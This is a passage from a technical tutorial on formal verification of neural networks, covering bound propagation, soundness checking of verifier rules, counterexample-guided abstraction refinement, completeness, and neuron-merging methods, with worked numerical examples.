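The same thing happens at the output of a classifier. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) gives a road-sign example in which the bounds are 1 to 3 for "stop" and 2 to 4 for "yield". These ranges overlap, so an incomplete verifier may have to return "unknown". The usual remedy is to split the problem into smaller parts and bound each one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines such splitting with linear bounds computed on graphics chips. Its library of bounds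 also supports recurrent networks and transformers.

Urban gives a slightly larger example from aircraft braking, a network with six inputs between −1 and 1 and four layers of three ReLU units. The property requires that one output always exceed the other. Interval analysis gives an upper bound on the first unit of each layer that grows from 6.14 in the first layer to 25.30, 118.99 and 1,054.08 in the next three.

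Part of this growth is real, because the weights are large. For example, the 6.14 is exact. But the weights also imply that the first unit in the second layer can never exceed about 17.57, so 25.30 is about 44% too high. Two of the units that feed this unit cannot reach their maximums together, because one needs the sixth input to be −1 and the other needs it to be 1.

Interval analysis puts the final difference between −6,171.35 and 5,000, and DeepPoly puts it between −1,424.80 and 9,072.12. Both ranges include negative values, so both analyses raise an alarm. Urban then runs DeepPoly together with a symbolic method and keeps the tighter bounds at every unit. This gives a range of 670.04 to 5,000, which proves the property. The symbolic method alone did no better than intervals, and intersecting the final ranges would only have given −1,424.80 to 5,000. Combining the bounds at every unit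 works better because a tighter range at an early unit also tightens the ranges computed from it.

Cells from interpretability work, such as a k-means cell or one side of a probe's boundary, can also extend to infinity, and the image of an unbounded region is usually unbounded too. The proof then also needs a bound on how large the activations can get within the scope, so that the tools can be applied to the part of the cell inside that bound.

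### Errors in the verifier's own rules

All of this relies on the bounding rules being correct. Suppose a programmer writes the upper line in the small layer as y/2 instead of y/2 + 1. At y = 2, ReLU gives 2 but the faulty bound is 1. The verifier would then bound the output by x1, and so by 1, when the output can reach 2. An abstract model built with this rule would be missing arrows, and nothing in its output would look wrong.

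People have traditionally checked a verifier's rules with pen-and-paper proofs, which take expertise and don't cover the changes that programmers later make for speed. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language, ConstraintFlow, for writing down the rules, and a program, ProveSound, that automatically checks whether each rule is sound.

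For the ReLU line, ProveSound must prove the inequality for every a below 0, every b above 0 and every y between them. It gives all three to a solver as unknowns, and the solver searches for values that satisfy these assumptions but violate the inequality. If the solver proves that there are none, the rule is sound. This rule is also easy to check by hand. When y is negative, ReLU gives 0 and the line is at least 0. When y is 0 or more, ReLU gives y, and the line minus y equals a(y − b)/(b − a), which cannot be negative because a is negative and y is at most b.

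A verifier has to work on any network, and checking every network individually is impossible. ProveSound models only the units that one of the verifier's rules refers to, leaves their values and bounds as unknowns, and assumes nothing about how the rest of the network is connected. Singh and colleagues proved that a rule that passes on this fragment is sound wherever it applies in a real network, for any number of layers up to a fixed width. The argument has the same form as the induction over tokens, with one local check per rule replacing a check of every network.

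ProveSound was tested on rules from six families of verifiers, including intervals, DeepPoly/CROWN and two kinds of zonotope. It checked most rules for simple operations such as ReLU in a few seconds or less, but took about 15 minutes to check DeepPoly's rule for a fully connected layer of up to 2,048 units. It also found the randomly planted bugs, within two seconds for simple operations and within about half an hour for the slowest pooling rules.

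ProveSound checks the mathematics of a rule but not the code that implements it in a verifier, so the code can still contain errors. Singh and colleagues also left out rules for smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh, because checking them may be undecidable.

A follow-up, *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), has language models propose new rules and uses the ConstraintFlow engine to help check them. It produced rules for functions that previously had no generally sound rule, including GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2. The language model doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the check should reject unsound rules.

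*SoundnessBench* (2024) exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. The benchmark consists of small networks with counterexamples that its creators know about but that common search methods fail to find. A verifier that declares one of these cases safe must have a bug.

Ordinary competition results are weaker evidence, because usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, so a false "safe" is penalised only if another entrant finds an input that disproves it. Ladner and colleagues describe one entrant, ACT, that runs sampled inputs through the network and checks that every value falls inside its computed bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals a bug, but passing the check does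 not rule out bugs.

Rounding can also make the computed bounds wrong even when the rule for computing them is correct. Carefully built tools round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the result of exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues proved that the interval also contains the deployed network's result if the verifier adds in the same order and number format as the network, but that it may not if the order can vary.

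### What an approximate abstraction costs

Many simplified models of a network are only approximately right, and a proof can allow for this if the size of the error has a known limit. Suppose that an engineer replaces each layer with a simpler one whose output differs from the original's by at most 0.1 on the same input. Suppose also that each original layer can at most double the distance between two inputs. If the error before a layer is at most e, the original layer turns it into at most 2e, and the replacement adds up to 0.1:

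new error ≤ 2e + 0.1

The bound starts at 0 and grows to 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 and 3.1 over the first five layers. After n layers it is 0.1 × (2ⁿ − 1), which is 409.5 for 12 layers, the depth of GPT-2-small. The doubling causes almost all of this growth. If each layer kept the incoming error the same size, the bound after 12 layers would be 1.2, and if each layer halved it, the bound would stay below 0.2.

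The limit of 0.1 must also hold for every vector the simplified network can pass to that layer. Measuring the gap on test data does not prove this.

The abstraction can stay sound if the engineer enlarges its cells by the size of the error. If the simplified network computes a value between 2.0 and 2.5, the original's value lies between −407.5 and 412. But in a network whose activations rarely exceed 10, that range overlaps every cell. The map then has an arrow from every cell to every other, including the unsafe ones, so it proves nothing. A known error per layer is therefore not enough to make an abstraction useful, because the errors compound across layers. Proofs about trained transformers face the same problem.

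The bound can be far too pessimistic, though, because it assumes that every layer amplifies the error as much as possible. In the one-unit network, for example, token 1 doubles any difference between two values of h above 0.3. If every step can also be off by 0.1, the general bound after 12 tokens is again 409.5.

With only tokens 0 and 1 in scope, no step leaves the cell from 0 up to 0.4. Token 1 moves the cell's states to between 0.1 and 0.3, and an error of 0.1 in either direction widens this range to between 0 and 0.4, with 0.4 still excluded. Token 0 moves them to 0.2, or to between 0.1 and 0.3 with the error. So h stays below 0.4 however long the string is.

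The general bound limits only how large the error could be, whereas the cell also limits the value of h. When h is below 0.3, token 1 sets it to 0.1 regardless of its exact value, which removes any earlier error. The proof can therefore allow for an error of 0.1 at each step and start again from the same cell. A margin of 0.1 is just enough. With the cut at 0.5 there is no margin, so even a tiny error would add an arrow from low to middle, and the proof would fail.

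## False alarms, completeness and refinement

When an abstract model has a path to an unsafe cell, an engineer has to find out whether any real run follows that path. If one does, the safety claim is false. Otherwise, the alarm is false, and the engineer has to change the cells.

### The refinement loop

The refinement loop takes an unsafe path from the abstract model and replays it on the real system. If no real run follows the path, it is spurious, so the loop splits a cell and checks the new model. The loop ends when a real run follows an unsafe path or the model has no unsafe paths left. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, explains how to find the cell to split.

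Replay works with sets of states. Suppose the path visits the cells c1, c2 and so on up to cn. Let S1 be the set of starting states that lie in c1, and compute each later set from the one before:

next S = F(S) ∩ gamma(next cell)

F(S) is again the set of states the network can reach in one step from S, and ∩ keeps only the states that belong to both sets. Each S contains the states a real run can be in after following the path that far. If the last set is not empty, a real run follows the whole path. If any set is empty, the path is spurious, and the replay stops in the cell just before the first empty set.

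Clarke and colleagues give an example with twelve states, numbered 1 to 12, in four cells of three. The abstract model has a path through all four cells. Replay reaches states 1, 2 and 3 in the first cell, 4, 5 and 6 in the second, only 9 in the third, and nothing in the fourth. State 9 is a *dead-end state*, because real runs reach it but cannot continue to the fourth cell. The arrow to the fourth cell comes from state 7, a *bad state*, which can move there but is not reached by any run. Any split that separates 7 from 9 removes the spurious path. State 8 is not reachable and cannot move to the fourth cell, so it can be grouped with either.

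States like 8 make it hard to keep the model small. When a state consists of several variables and the splits have to be made variable by variable, finding the split that adds the fewest cells is NP-hard. If there are no states like 8, a fast algorithm finds the best split. Clarke and colleagues therefore group these states with the bad states, which always removes the path but may create more cells than necessary.

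On three industrial chip designs, the loop cut checking time by factors of about 11, 15 and 41 compared with a method that only discarded variables with no influence on the property. The largest design had 190 one-bit registers.

### A sequence of cuts that never ends

We first divide the states of the one-unit network with tokens 0 and 1 into two cells, "safe" for h below 0.9 and "unsafe" for the rest. Token 1 moves the safe state 0.8 to 1.1, so the abstract model has an arrow from safe to unsafe and raises an alarm.

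The network starts at 0, from which token 0 leads to 0.2 and token 1 to 0.1. Neither is unsafe, so the alarm is false. The dead-end state is 0. The bad states are those that token 1 moves to 0.9 or more:

2h − 0.6 + 0.1 ≥ 0.9, which means h ≥ 0.7

Cutting at exactly 0.7 still leaves a spurious path to the unsafe cell. The cut seems natural because it creates a cell containing all the safe states that can step into danger and no others. But token 1 moves 0.65 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1.1, so the new model has a two-step path to the unsafe cell. This path is spurious because the network can't reach 0.7 or higher from 0 in one step. Of the states below 0.7, only those from 0.6 up can step to 0.7 or more, so the next cut is at 0.6, followed by cuts at 0.55 and 0.525.

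Each cut halves the distance to 0.5, so the nth cut is at 0.5 + 0.4/2ⁿ. States always remain between 0.5 and the latest cut, and token 1 can move some of them past it. The model therefore always contains another spurious path, so the loop never ends.

Cutting at 0.5 after the first alarm ends the loop immediately. This cut also separates 0 from the bad states, and it produces the three cells used in the earlier proof, where no token leads out of the lowest cell.

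The sequence of cuts never ends, but after n cuts the model's shortest path to the unsafe cell has n + 1 steps, which proves that no string of n tokens or fewer is unsafe. This could be enough for a system that stops after a fixed number of tokens, although a limit of 1,024 tokens would take 1,024 cuts by this method.

Clarke and colleagues' splitting rule, which separates the dead-end states from all others, does better here. It first isolates 0, then 0.1 and 0.2. These three values lead only to one another, so the loop ends after two refinements. But it ends only because the network never takes any other value. If token 0 instead moved h halfway towards 0.4, repeating it would give 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on. Each refinement would isolate only finitely many of these values, so the loop would never end. A cut at 0.5 would still prove the claim immediately.

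Clarke and colleagues prove that their loop always ends for a finite system, because every cell must contain at least one state, which limits the number of splits. The one-unit network is finite when it runs in double precision. The cuts at 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and so on would stop after about 52, when no number is left between 0.5 and the latest cut. This guarantee has no practical value for larger networks. A single residual-stream vector in GPT-2-small, stored as 768 16-bit numbers, has 2 to the power 12,288 possible bit patterns.

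A good guess at the cut helps. Token 1 leaves h unchanged at 0.5, and someone who saw only the cuts at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55 could also have extrapolated to that value. The guess needs no separate justification, because the step condition tests it. A cut at 0.5 passes, and a cut at 0.52 fails because token 1 moves 0.515 to 0.53. Radhia Cousot's jump to infinity was a guess of the same kind. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* draws the same contrast for programs. Refinement adds new elements "state by state without termination guarantee", while the designers of an analyser look for one description that covers all of them. The paper concludes that automating this design work remains the main difficulty.

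### When the alarm is real

If token 2 is also in scope, cutting at the exact bad states does end, but it ends with a real counterexample instead of a proof of safety. The first five alarms are false and lead to cuts at 0.7, 0.56, 0.42, 0.28 and 0.14. After the fifth cut, the shortest path to the unsafe cell has six steps, and its replay succeeds with the string 0, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, so the sixth alarm is true.

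Replay is harder for a language model. GPT-2-small could be in about 2.5 billion states after two freely chosen tokens, so an engineer may have to search for a prompt that follows the path. Failing to find one does not prove that the path is spurious.

Mistaking a real path for a spurious one only wastes time, because splitting cells and recomputing the arrows keeps the model sound. The real path survives every split, so the alarm returns. But deleting the arrow that caused the alarm because no test used it is unsound, since a longer string may use it.

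### What completeness requires

An abstraction is complete for a step F if, for every set of states S,

alpha(F(S)) = alpha(F(gamma(alpha(S))))

The left side is the set of labels of the states reached from S in one real step. The right side is computed the same way, but only after S is enlarged to include every state that shares a label with some member of S. For a sound abstraction, the right side always contains the left. Completeness means that the two sides are equal, so replacing the states with their labels before the step adds no labels to the result.

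Ranzato and Tapparo give an example in which whole numbers are labelled "negative", "zero" or "positive". The labels are complete for squaring, because the sign of a square depends only on the sign of the original number. They are not complete for addition, because a negative number plus a positive one could have any sign if only the labels are known, even when the actual sum is zero, as with −1 and 1.

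Spurious counterexamples and failures of completeness are closely linked. Let S be the set of states that real runs reach in the cell where a replay breaks down. No state in S can step to the next cell on the path, so the left side of the equation omits the next cell. Some other state in the same cell can take that step, so the right side includes the next cell, and the equation fails for S.

Conversely, if the equation is true for every S, a real run that has reached one cell on an abstract path can also reach the next. Every abstract path is therefore real, and if the unsafe cells contain only unsafe states, there are no false alarms.

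This argument assumes the model has only arrows that some state in the cell can take. When a verifier computes the arrows from intervals or other loose bounds, an alarm may come from an arrow that no state can take. Tighter bounds can remove such an arrow without adding cells, so it makes sense to try them before splitting any cells.

Completeness is rare. *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues) cites a proof that, for every nontrivial abstraction, there is a program on which any sound analysis using that abstraction raises a false alarm. Under mild conditions, there is a smallest refinement that restores completeness, but it may have to distinguish every concrete state, in which case it no longer simplifies anything.

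### Completeness only where it matters

For a proof, the equation only has to hold for the sets of states that runs in scope produce, not for every S. Bruni and colleagues call this weaker requirement local completeness.

The three cells with a cut at 0.5 show the difference. Tokens 0 and 1 lead only to low states from the starting state and from every other state in the low cell, so the equation holds for {0}. It fails for {0.6} because the network can step from 0.6 to 0.2 (low) or 0.7 (middle), while other states in the middle cell can also step to high. This failure is harmless because no run in scope reaches 0.6.

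Whether an abstraction is locally complete depends on the scope. Bruni and colleagues consider a program that takes the absolute value of an odd number. The result is never 0, but an interval that contains both −1 and 1 also contains 0. An interval analysis would therefore raise a false alarm if the program then divided by the result. If the scope contains only negative odd numbers, the same analysis raises no alarm.

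Bruni and colleagues also developed a logic that combines a sound abstraction with a set Q of states that the program definitely reaches. In their example, a program starts with the number 1 or 999 and repeatedly adds or subtracts 1, keeping the result between 0 and 1,000. The logic derives Q = {0, 2, 1000}. The smallest interval containing Q is 0 to 1,000, which is also the smallest interval containing every value the program can reach. This proves that the number never exceeds 1,000 and disproves the claim that it is always at least 100, since the program can reach 0 and 2.

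Recorded runs of a neural network could serve as Q. Suppose a sound model shows which cells the network might reach, and recorded runs have visited all of them. If the unsafe cells contain only unsafe states, the recordings show that every alarm is real. The recordings cannot replace the sound model, because they don't show whether the network can reach cells that no run has visited.

When local completeness fails, the abstraction can sometimes be repaired with very few new labels. In *Abstract interpretation repair*, Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for refining an abstraction only as far as necessary to remove false alarms. In *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2025) apply it to a model of a car at a traffic light. They check the true claim that whenever the light is green, the car is driving in the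 next state. The first analysis raises a false alarm because the smallest label that covers the two green states also covers others. Adding a label for exactly those two states, and another for its overlap with an existing label, removes the alarm. The old labels can stay because this approach allows labels to overlap. But as in the refinement loop, fixing one failure can bring back an earlier one, and the process may never end.

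Another remedy is to apply the labels less often. Suppose the one-unit network has only the cells "safe" and "unsafe", and that receiving token 0 and then token 1 takes its state to 0.2 and then to 0.1. An analysis that labels the state after each token records only "safe" after the first, so it raises a false alarm because token 1 could lead from some safe states to unsafe ones. An analysis that treats the two tokens as a single step finds only the final state, 0.1, and raises no alarm. For a transformer, this is a reason to compare labelling after every layer with labelling once per token. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026), a theoretical study of local completeness, suggests using its results to divide a program into parts so that analysing them in sequence loses as little precision as possible.

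### Grouping states with the same future

When S contains a single state, the completeness equation requires that the state can reach the same cells in one step as its whole cell can. All the states in a cell must therefore have the same possible next cells.

If, in addition, no cell mixes safe and unsafe states, the grouping is a *bisimulation*. For any two states in the same cell, whenever the network can step from one into some cell, it can also step from the other into that cell, and the two runs can continue to match in this way however long they last. Ranzato and Tapparo prove the connection in terms of backward steps, showing that a grouping is a bisimulation exactly when no cell mixes labels and, for every cell, the set of states that can step into it is a union of whole cells.

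The coarsest bisimulation for the one-unit network with tokens 0 and 1 has infinitely many cells:

| Cell | Repeats of token 1 needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|
| h of 0.9 or more | 0 |
| from 0.7 up to 0.9 | 1 |
| from 0.6 up to 0.7 | 2 |
| from 0.55 up to 0.6 | 3 |
| and so on towards 0.5 | 4, 5, 6, … |
| from 0 to 0.5 | never |

The endless refinement was producing these cells one at a time. They give the exact number of steps to danger from any state, which the safety claim doesn't require. Knowing that h starts below 0.5 and stays there is enough to show that it never reaches 0.9.

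A bisimulation of a language model would usually be far too large as well. If two texts differ in one fact, and that difference could change the model's answer to some later question, a bisimulation whose labels include the model's answers has to put the texts in different cells. The number of cells therefore grows with the number of facts a text can contain.

### Why a "safe" result does not need completeness

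A "safe" result from an incomplete abstraction is as reliable as one from a complete abstraction, because the soundness proof does not assume completeness. Extra arrows can cause false alarms, but they cannot remove a real path. For example, the cut at 0.5 gives an incomplete abstraction, but the proof is still valid.

A reviewer should therefore not mark down a safety argument because its abstraction sometimes raises false alarms. The absence of false alarms is no evidence for the argument either, since an abstraction built from recorded runs may raise none simply because it lacks the transitions that would cause them.

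### Readable cells and provable cells

Interpretability researchers usually choose labels that mean something to people, such as "French text" or "request for help with a cyber-attack". A safety proof needs cells drawn so that the network's internal state cannot move from a safe cell to an unsafe one. Cells drawn to match the labels may not meet this requirement.

Suppose researchers find that h in the one-unit network is at least 0.6 when the text is about fraud and below 0.6 otherwise. The labels "fraud" and "other" are then accurate and easy to understand. But a boundary at 0.6 causes a false alarm, because token 1 can move some "other" states past it. Adding a boundary at 0.5 completes the proof and splits "other" into two parts. The part between 0.5 and 0.6 corresponds to no topic. Its states are alike in that enough repeats of token 1 would make any of them unsafe, except 0.5 itself.

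Refinement can require infinitely many labels, even when it starts with only the signs of whole numbers. Ranzato and Tapparo refine the three sign labels so that squaring all the numbers with a given label produces exactly the numbers that some label covers. The first refinement adds a label for perfect squares. Squaring those gives fourth powers, which need their own label, then eighth powers do too, and so on without end. Few people would think of "eighth power" as a useful category in the way that "positive" is.

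The number of possible lists of active features would also grow quickly. If a proof also has to distinguish weak features from strong ones, each feature can be inactive, weak or strong, and thirty features allow about 206 trillion labels instead of about a billion. Verifiers that merge similar neurons and split them again after a false alarm involve a related trade-off between size and precision.

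Readable cells are sometimes enough to prove safety. In the one-unit network with tokens 0 and 1, for example, a readable boundary at 0.4 would be enough. It is therefore worth testing the readable cells before refining them. If the proof fails, splitting the cells preserves their names, because each new cell lies inside exactly one old cell. An engineer can still report that the network is in "other", but the reason it is safe there may be that h is below 0.5. Readers of the safety argument would then have to accept a numerical reason that matches no familiar concept.

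### Precision also depends on the network

The choice of abstraction is only partly responsible for false alarms. Consider two small networks with one input x between 0 and 1:

first output = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x)

second output = ReLU(x)

Both networks return x for every input x between 0 and 1. Interval analysis gives the exact output range, 0 to 1, for the second network. For the first, it subtracts a range of 0 to 1 from a range of 0 to 2, which gives −1 to 2. Neither network's output is ever negative, but interval analysis proves this only for the second.

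Wang, Albarghouthi and Jha (2020), in *Abstract Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, prove that any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs can be approximated by a network that interval analysis bounds accurately. For any error δ above 0, there is a network such that, for every box of inputs in the set, interval analysis gives lower and upper bounds on the network's output that are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box. Baader and colleagues had proved this for ReLU networks, and Wang and colleagues extended it to most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh.

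Their proof builds the network by dividing the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/3 and laying a fine grid over the inputs. For each slice, a small network detects whether the input is in a part of the grid where f lies above that slice, and adds δ/3 to the output if so. The errors from the detectors and the interval analysis total at most three slices, or δ.

Therefore, if an ideal robust classifier exists, some network gives the same answers on a chosen set of inputs and can be proved robust around them using intervals, as long as the ideal classifier is never exactly on its decision boundary there. So intervals, the simplest abstraction, are no obstacle in principle. But the construction is not a practical way to build large networks, since a grid with only two divisions along each of 768 dimensions has about 10^231 boxes. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point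 Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) studies the same question for networks that compute with floating-point numbers, using intervals that contain every output the rounded network can produce.

The theorem does not guarantee tight bounds for a network trained in the ordinary way, and many such networks don't have them. Developers who want a proof can account for this during training, and Wang and colleagues cite several groups that have used abstract interpretation to train more robust models. An outside assessor cannot change the weights, only the cells, the bounds or the claim.

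## Merging neurons inside network verifiers

An assessor who cannot retrain a network can still verify a smaller network in its place. Since 2019, several groups have built such smaller networks by merging neurons, and some of their tools split the merged neurons after a false alarm. This work applies soundness and refinement to trained networks, though mostly small ones.

Merging neurons is different from grouping activation vectors into a state map. In a table of recorded activations with one row for each input and one column for each neuron, k-means on the rows groups similar vectors, and each group becomes a cell of the map. Merging neurons groups the columns instead, and each group becomes one neuron of a smaller network. That network has no cells or arrows, but it still turns an input into an output, so an ordinary verifier can analyse it.

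### Merging neurons that push the output the same way

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build a small network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the small network's output always stays below a limit, the original's does too. Adding a few neurons can usually turn a property of several outputs into a limit on one output.

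The method first sorts the hidden neurons by their effect on the output. Raising the value of an "up" neuron raises the output, and raising the value of a "down" neuron lowers it. Some neurons raise the output through some connections and lower it through others. For example, if a neuron has an outgoing weight of 2 to one up neuron, −1 to another up neuron and 4 to a down neuron, the first connection raises the output and the other two lower it. The method replaces such a neuron with copies that have the same incoming weights but divide the outgoing ones among them, so that each copy either only raises or only lowers the output. Together, the copies have exactly the same effect as the original neuron.

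Elboher and colleagues also separate positive and negative outgoing weights, which gives four types of neuron. The neuron above needs three copies, and in the worst case the network becomes four times larger before merging starts.

Two neurons in the same layer can merge if they have the same type. On each incoming connection, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights if they are up neurons and the smaller if they are down neurons. Its outgoing weights are the sums of the original ones. A merged up neuron is therefore at least as active as either neuron it replaces, and a merged down neuron is no more active than either, so merging never lowers the network's output. Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

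Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and four hidden neurons:

| Neuron | Value | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(2·x1 − x2) | 1 |
| B | ReLU(x1 + x2) | 1 |
| C | ReLU(x1) | −1 |
| D | ReLU(x1 − x2) | −1 |

The claim is that the output stays below 4. This is true, because the largest output is 2, when both inputs are 1.

A and B are up neurons. Their larger incoming weights are 2 and 1, so they merge into ReLU(2·x1 + x2) with an outgoing weight of 2. C and D are down neurons and merge into ReLU(x1 − x2) with an outgoing weight of −2. The small network's output is then

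2·ReLU(2·x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2)

This reaches 6 when both inputs are 1, so the verifier reports a counterexample. Running the original network once on that input gives 1 + 2 − 1 − 0 = 2, which shows that the counterexample is spurious.

To choose a split, Elboher and colleagues look for the neuron that merging distorted most on this input. They multiply the change in each incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value and take the largest product. For A, the weight from x2 went from −1 to 1 and the value went from 1 to 3, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. B and C score 1, and D scores 0. Separating A from B gives

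ReLU(2·x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2)

which is never more than 3. The claim holds for this network of three neurons, and so for the original. Proving that the output stays below 2.5 would take a second split, which restores all four neurons.

These splits must end, unlike the cuts that approached 0.5 in the one-unit network, because there are only finitely many neurons to separate. The merging rule requires that incoming values never be negative, which is guaranteed when they come from a ReLU layer. If x1 could be −1, a weight of 2 would contribute −2 and a weight of 1 would contribute −1, so choosing the larger weight would lower the merged neuron's value.

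### What the merging gained

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, 45 networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden neurons. They checked two properties on every network with the verifier Marabou, allowing 20 hours per problem. Marabou solved 35 of the 90 problems alone and 58 with merging. On the problems that both versions solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045.

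The second experiment tested whether small changes to an input could change the advice. Merging cut the median time from 15.07 seconds to 0.026 on problems that both versions solved. However, Marabou solved only 805 of the 900 problems with merging, compared with 893 without it.

The initial copying is one likely reason. On the first set of properties, the networks that finally gave an answer averaged 385 neurons, more than the original 310 (including inputs and outputs). *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) reduces the copying by sorting neurons only into up and down, which at most doubles the network. The neuron with outgoing weights of 2, −1 and 4 then needs two copies instead of three.

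They also added a second way to remove a neuron, by freezing it at a constant. Freezing sets an up neuron to its upper bound and a down neuron to its lower bound, so again the output can only rise. In the four-neuron example, A never exceeds 2. Freezing only A at 2 gives a maximum output of 3, which proves the claim at once. Merging A with B instead gives an output of 5 when both inputs are 1.

Using two kinds of step complicates refinement, because undoing steps in an arbitrary order can produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original. Liu and colleagues therefore record which steps depend on which, and undo a step only if no remaining step depends on it.

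Their tool, NARv, took an average of 50 seconds on ACAS Xu robustness problems with the smallest input changes, while two versions of the 2019 method took 629 and 1,373 seconds. With changes four times as large and a one-hour limit, NARv solved 886 of 900 problems and the older versions solved 327 and 233. NARv's final networks had between 210 and 271 hidden neurons on average, so most of the original 300 were still needed. The older method's final networks had between 684 and 887.

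The same study used two image classifiers. One has 512 hidden neurons and recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other has 600 and sorts small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. On the hardest MNIST setting, merging and freezing raised the number of problems Marabou solved from 7 to 20 out of 25. On the two hardest CIFAR-10 settings, Marabou alone solved none of the 12 problems within ten hours each, and with NARv it solved 7. On the easiest MNIST setting, NARv took 100 seconds and Marabou alone took 60, because building a smaller network takes more time than it saves when the problem is already easy.

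### Merging neurons that behave alike on data

Many neurons in a trained network do nearly the same thing, which suggests merging those that behave alike. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs a set of images through the network, records each neuron's activations, and uses k-means to group neurons with similar activations. It keeps the neuron nearest the centre of each group, gives it the group's combined outgoing weights, and deletes the rest.

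Merging neurons can shrink a wide network a great deal. In an MNIST classifier with six layers of 1,000 neurons, it removed 62% of the hidden neurons with almost no loss of accuracy. The DeepPoly verifier timed out after an hour on the original network but finished in under 21 minutes on the smaller one. Engineers can then deploy the smaller network, or keep the original and bound the difference between the two.

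Ashok and colleagues give a formula that widens DeepPoly's bounds to account for the difference between the reduced network and the original, but as more neurons are removed, the bounds soon become too wide to prove robustness. They tested a network with six layers of 300 neurons on 200 images. DeepPoly proved the original network robust on 197 of them in 48 minutes. With 13% of the neurons removed, the method still proved the original robust on 195, in 36 minutes. With 18% removed, that number fell to 63, and with 19% removed it fell to zero, even though DeepPoly could still prove the smaller network robust on 196.

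The formula itself is also unsound, because it measures how far each neuron is from its representative only on the sampled images, while the claim covers all the altered images around them. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(10x), the output is their sum, and the only sampled input is 0. Both neurons give 0 there, so the measured distance is 0. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, keeping the first neuron and doubling its outgoing weight gives an output of at most 0.2, but the original network's output reaches 1.1. A sound version needs the largest distance over the whole region.

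Whether merging is sound also depends on the nonlinear function. In Prabhakar and colleagues' *interval neural networks*, a merged neuron has a range for each weight, and the network's output is every result that weights within those ranges can produce. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) shows that this method is sound for ReLU but can be unsound for leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of turning them into 0.

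In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, an input of 1 reaches two hidden neurons through weights of 1 and −1. With a leaky ReLU that halves negative numbers, the neurons give 1 and −0.5, and each passes its value to a separate output. After merging, both outputs are a single hidden value multiplied by nonnegative weights. They can't have opposite signs, so no choice of weights can give the original outputs of 1 and −0.5. With ReLU, the second neuron gives 0 instead, and the merged network can produce the original outputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove necessary and sufficient conditions on the nonlinear function for merging to be sound, and describe changes that extend the method to common functions that don't meet them.

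### Bounding the merged neurons over the whole scope

Ladner and Althoff's *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) also merges neurons with similar values, but it computes similarity from bounds that hold for every input in scope. Before processing a layer, the method computes an interval for each neuron's output. It puts neurons whose intervals lie close to the same value into one bucket. It then removes those neurons and adds an interval to the next layer that covers everything they could have contributed.

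Suppose one neuron always outputs a value between 0.97 and 0.99, another always outputs a value between 0.98 and 1.00, and their weights to a neuron in the next layer are 2 and −1. Together they contribute between 2 × 0.97 − 1.00 = 0.94 and 2 × 0.99 − 0.98 = 1.00 to that neuron's input. Replacing both neurons with this interval loses a little precision but is still sound. This replacement works for any nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, including sigmoid and tanh.

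The method automatically sets how close the values must be. It starts with a very small network and enlarges it whenever the proof fails, until the proof succeeds or the original network is restored. On MNIST classifiers with two to six layers of 256 neurons, it kept only 5% to 15% of the neurons on average and still verified every image. According to Ladner and Althoff, clustering on data leaves 80% to 90% of neurons when it must provide formal error bounds.

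Much of this reduction comes from covering only a small set of inputs. In one ReLU network with six layers of 200 neurons, 29% of the neurons remained when each pixel could change by 0.001, and 56% when it could change by 0.005. The merged network is valid only for inputs in the set used to compute the intervals, so a different image generally needs a different merged network.

One exception is a network that controls a hovering drone. Once the drone has nearly settled, an engineer can take the set of states it might be in, enlarge that set slightly, and merge neurons for the enlarged set. The resulting smaller network can be used for every later step, as long as the drone's possible states stay inside the enlarged set. If every step that starts in this set also ends in it, the set meets the step condition for an inductive invariant.

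### Activation patterns that data suggests and a verifier proves

Engineers can also use recorded activations to choose a scope. An *activation pattern* specifies which neurons in a chosen set of ReLU neurons are on (positive) and which are off (zero). An engineer might notice that certain neurons are nearly always on, and others off, when a classifier processes a 7, and then use a verifier to try to prove that every input with that pattern gets the label 7. The pattern is an abstract state, and gamma maps it to the set of all inputs that produce it, recorded or not.

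In the four-neuron example, the inputs (0.1, 0.6), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.9) all leave A off, and the outputs are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. These runs suggest that the output never exceeds 1 when A is off, which can be proved. A is off exactly when 2·x1 is at most x2. Then x1 is also at most x2, so D is off too. The output is therefore B − C = (x1 + x2) − x1 = x2, which is at most 1.

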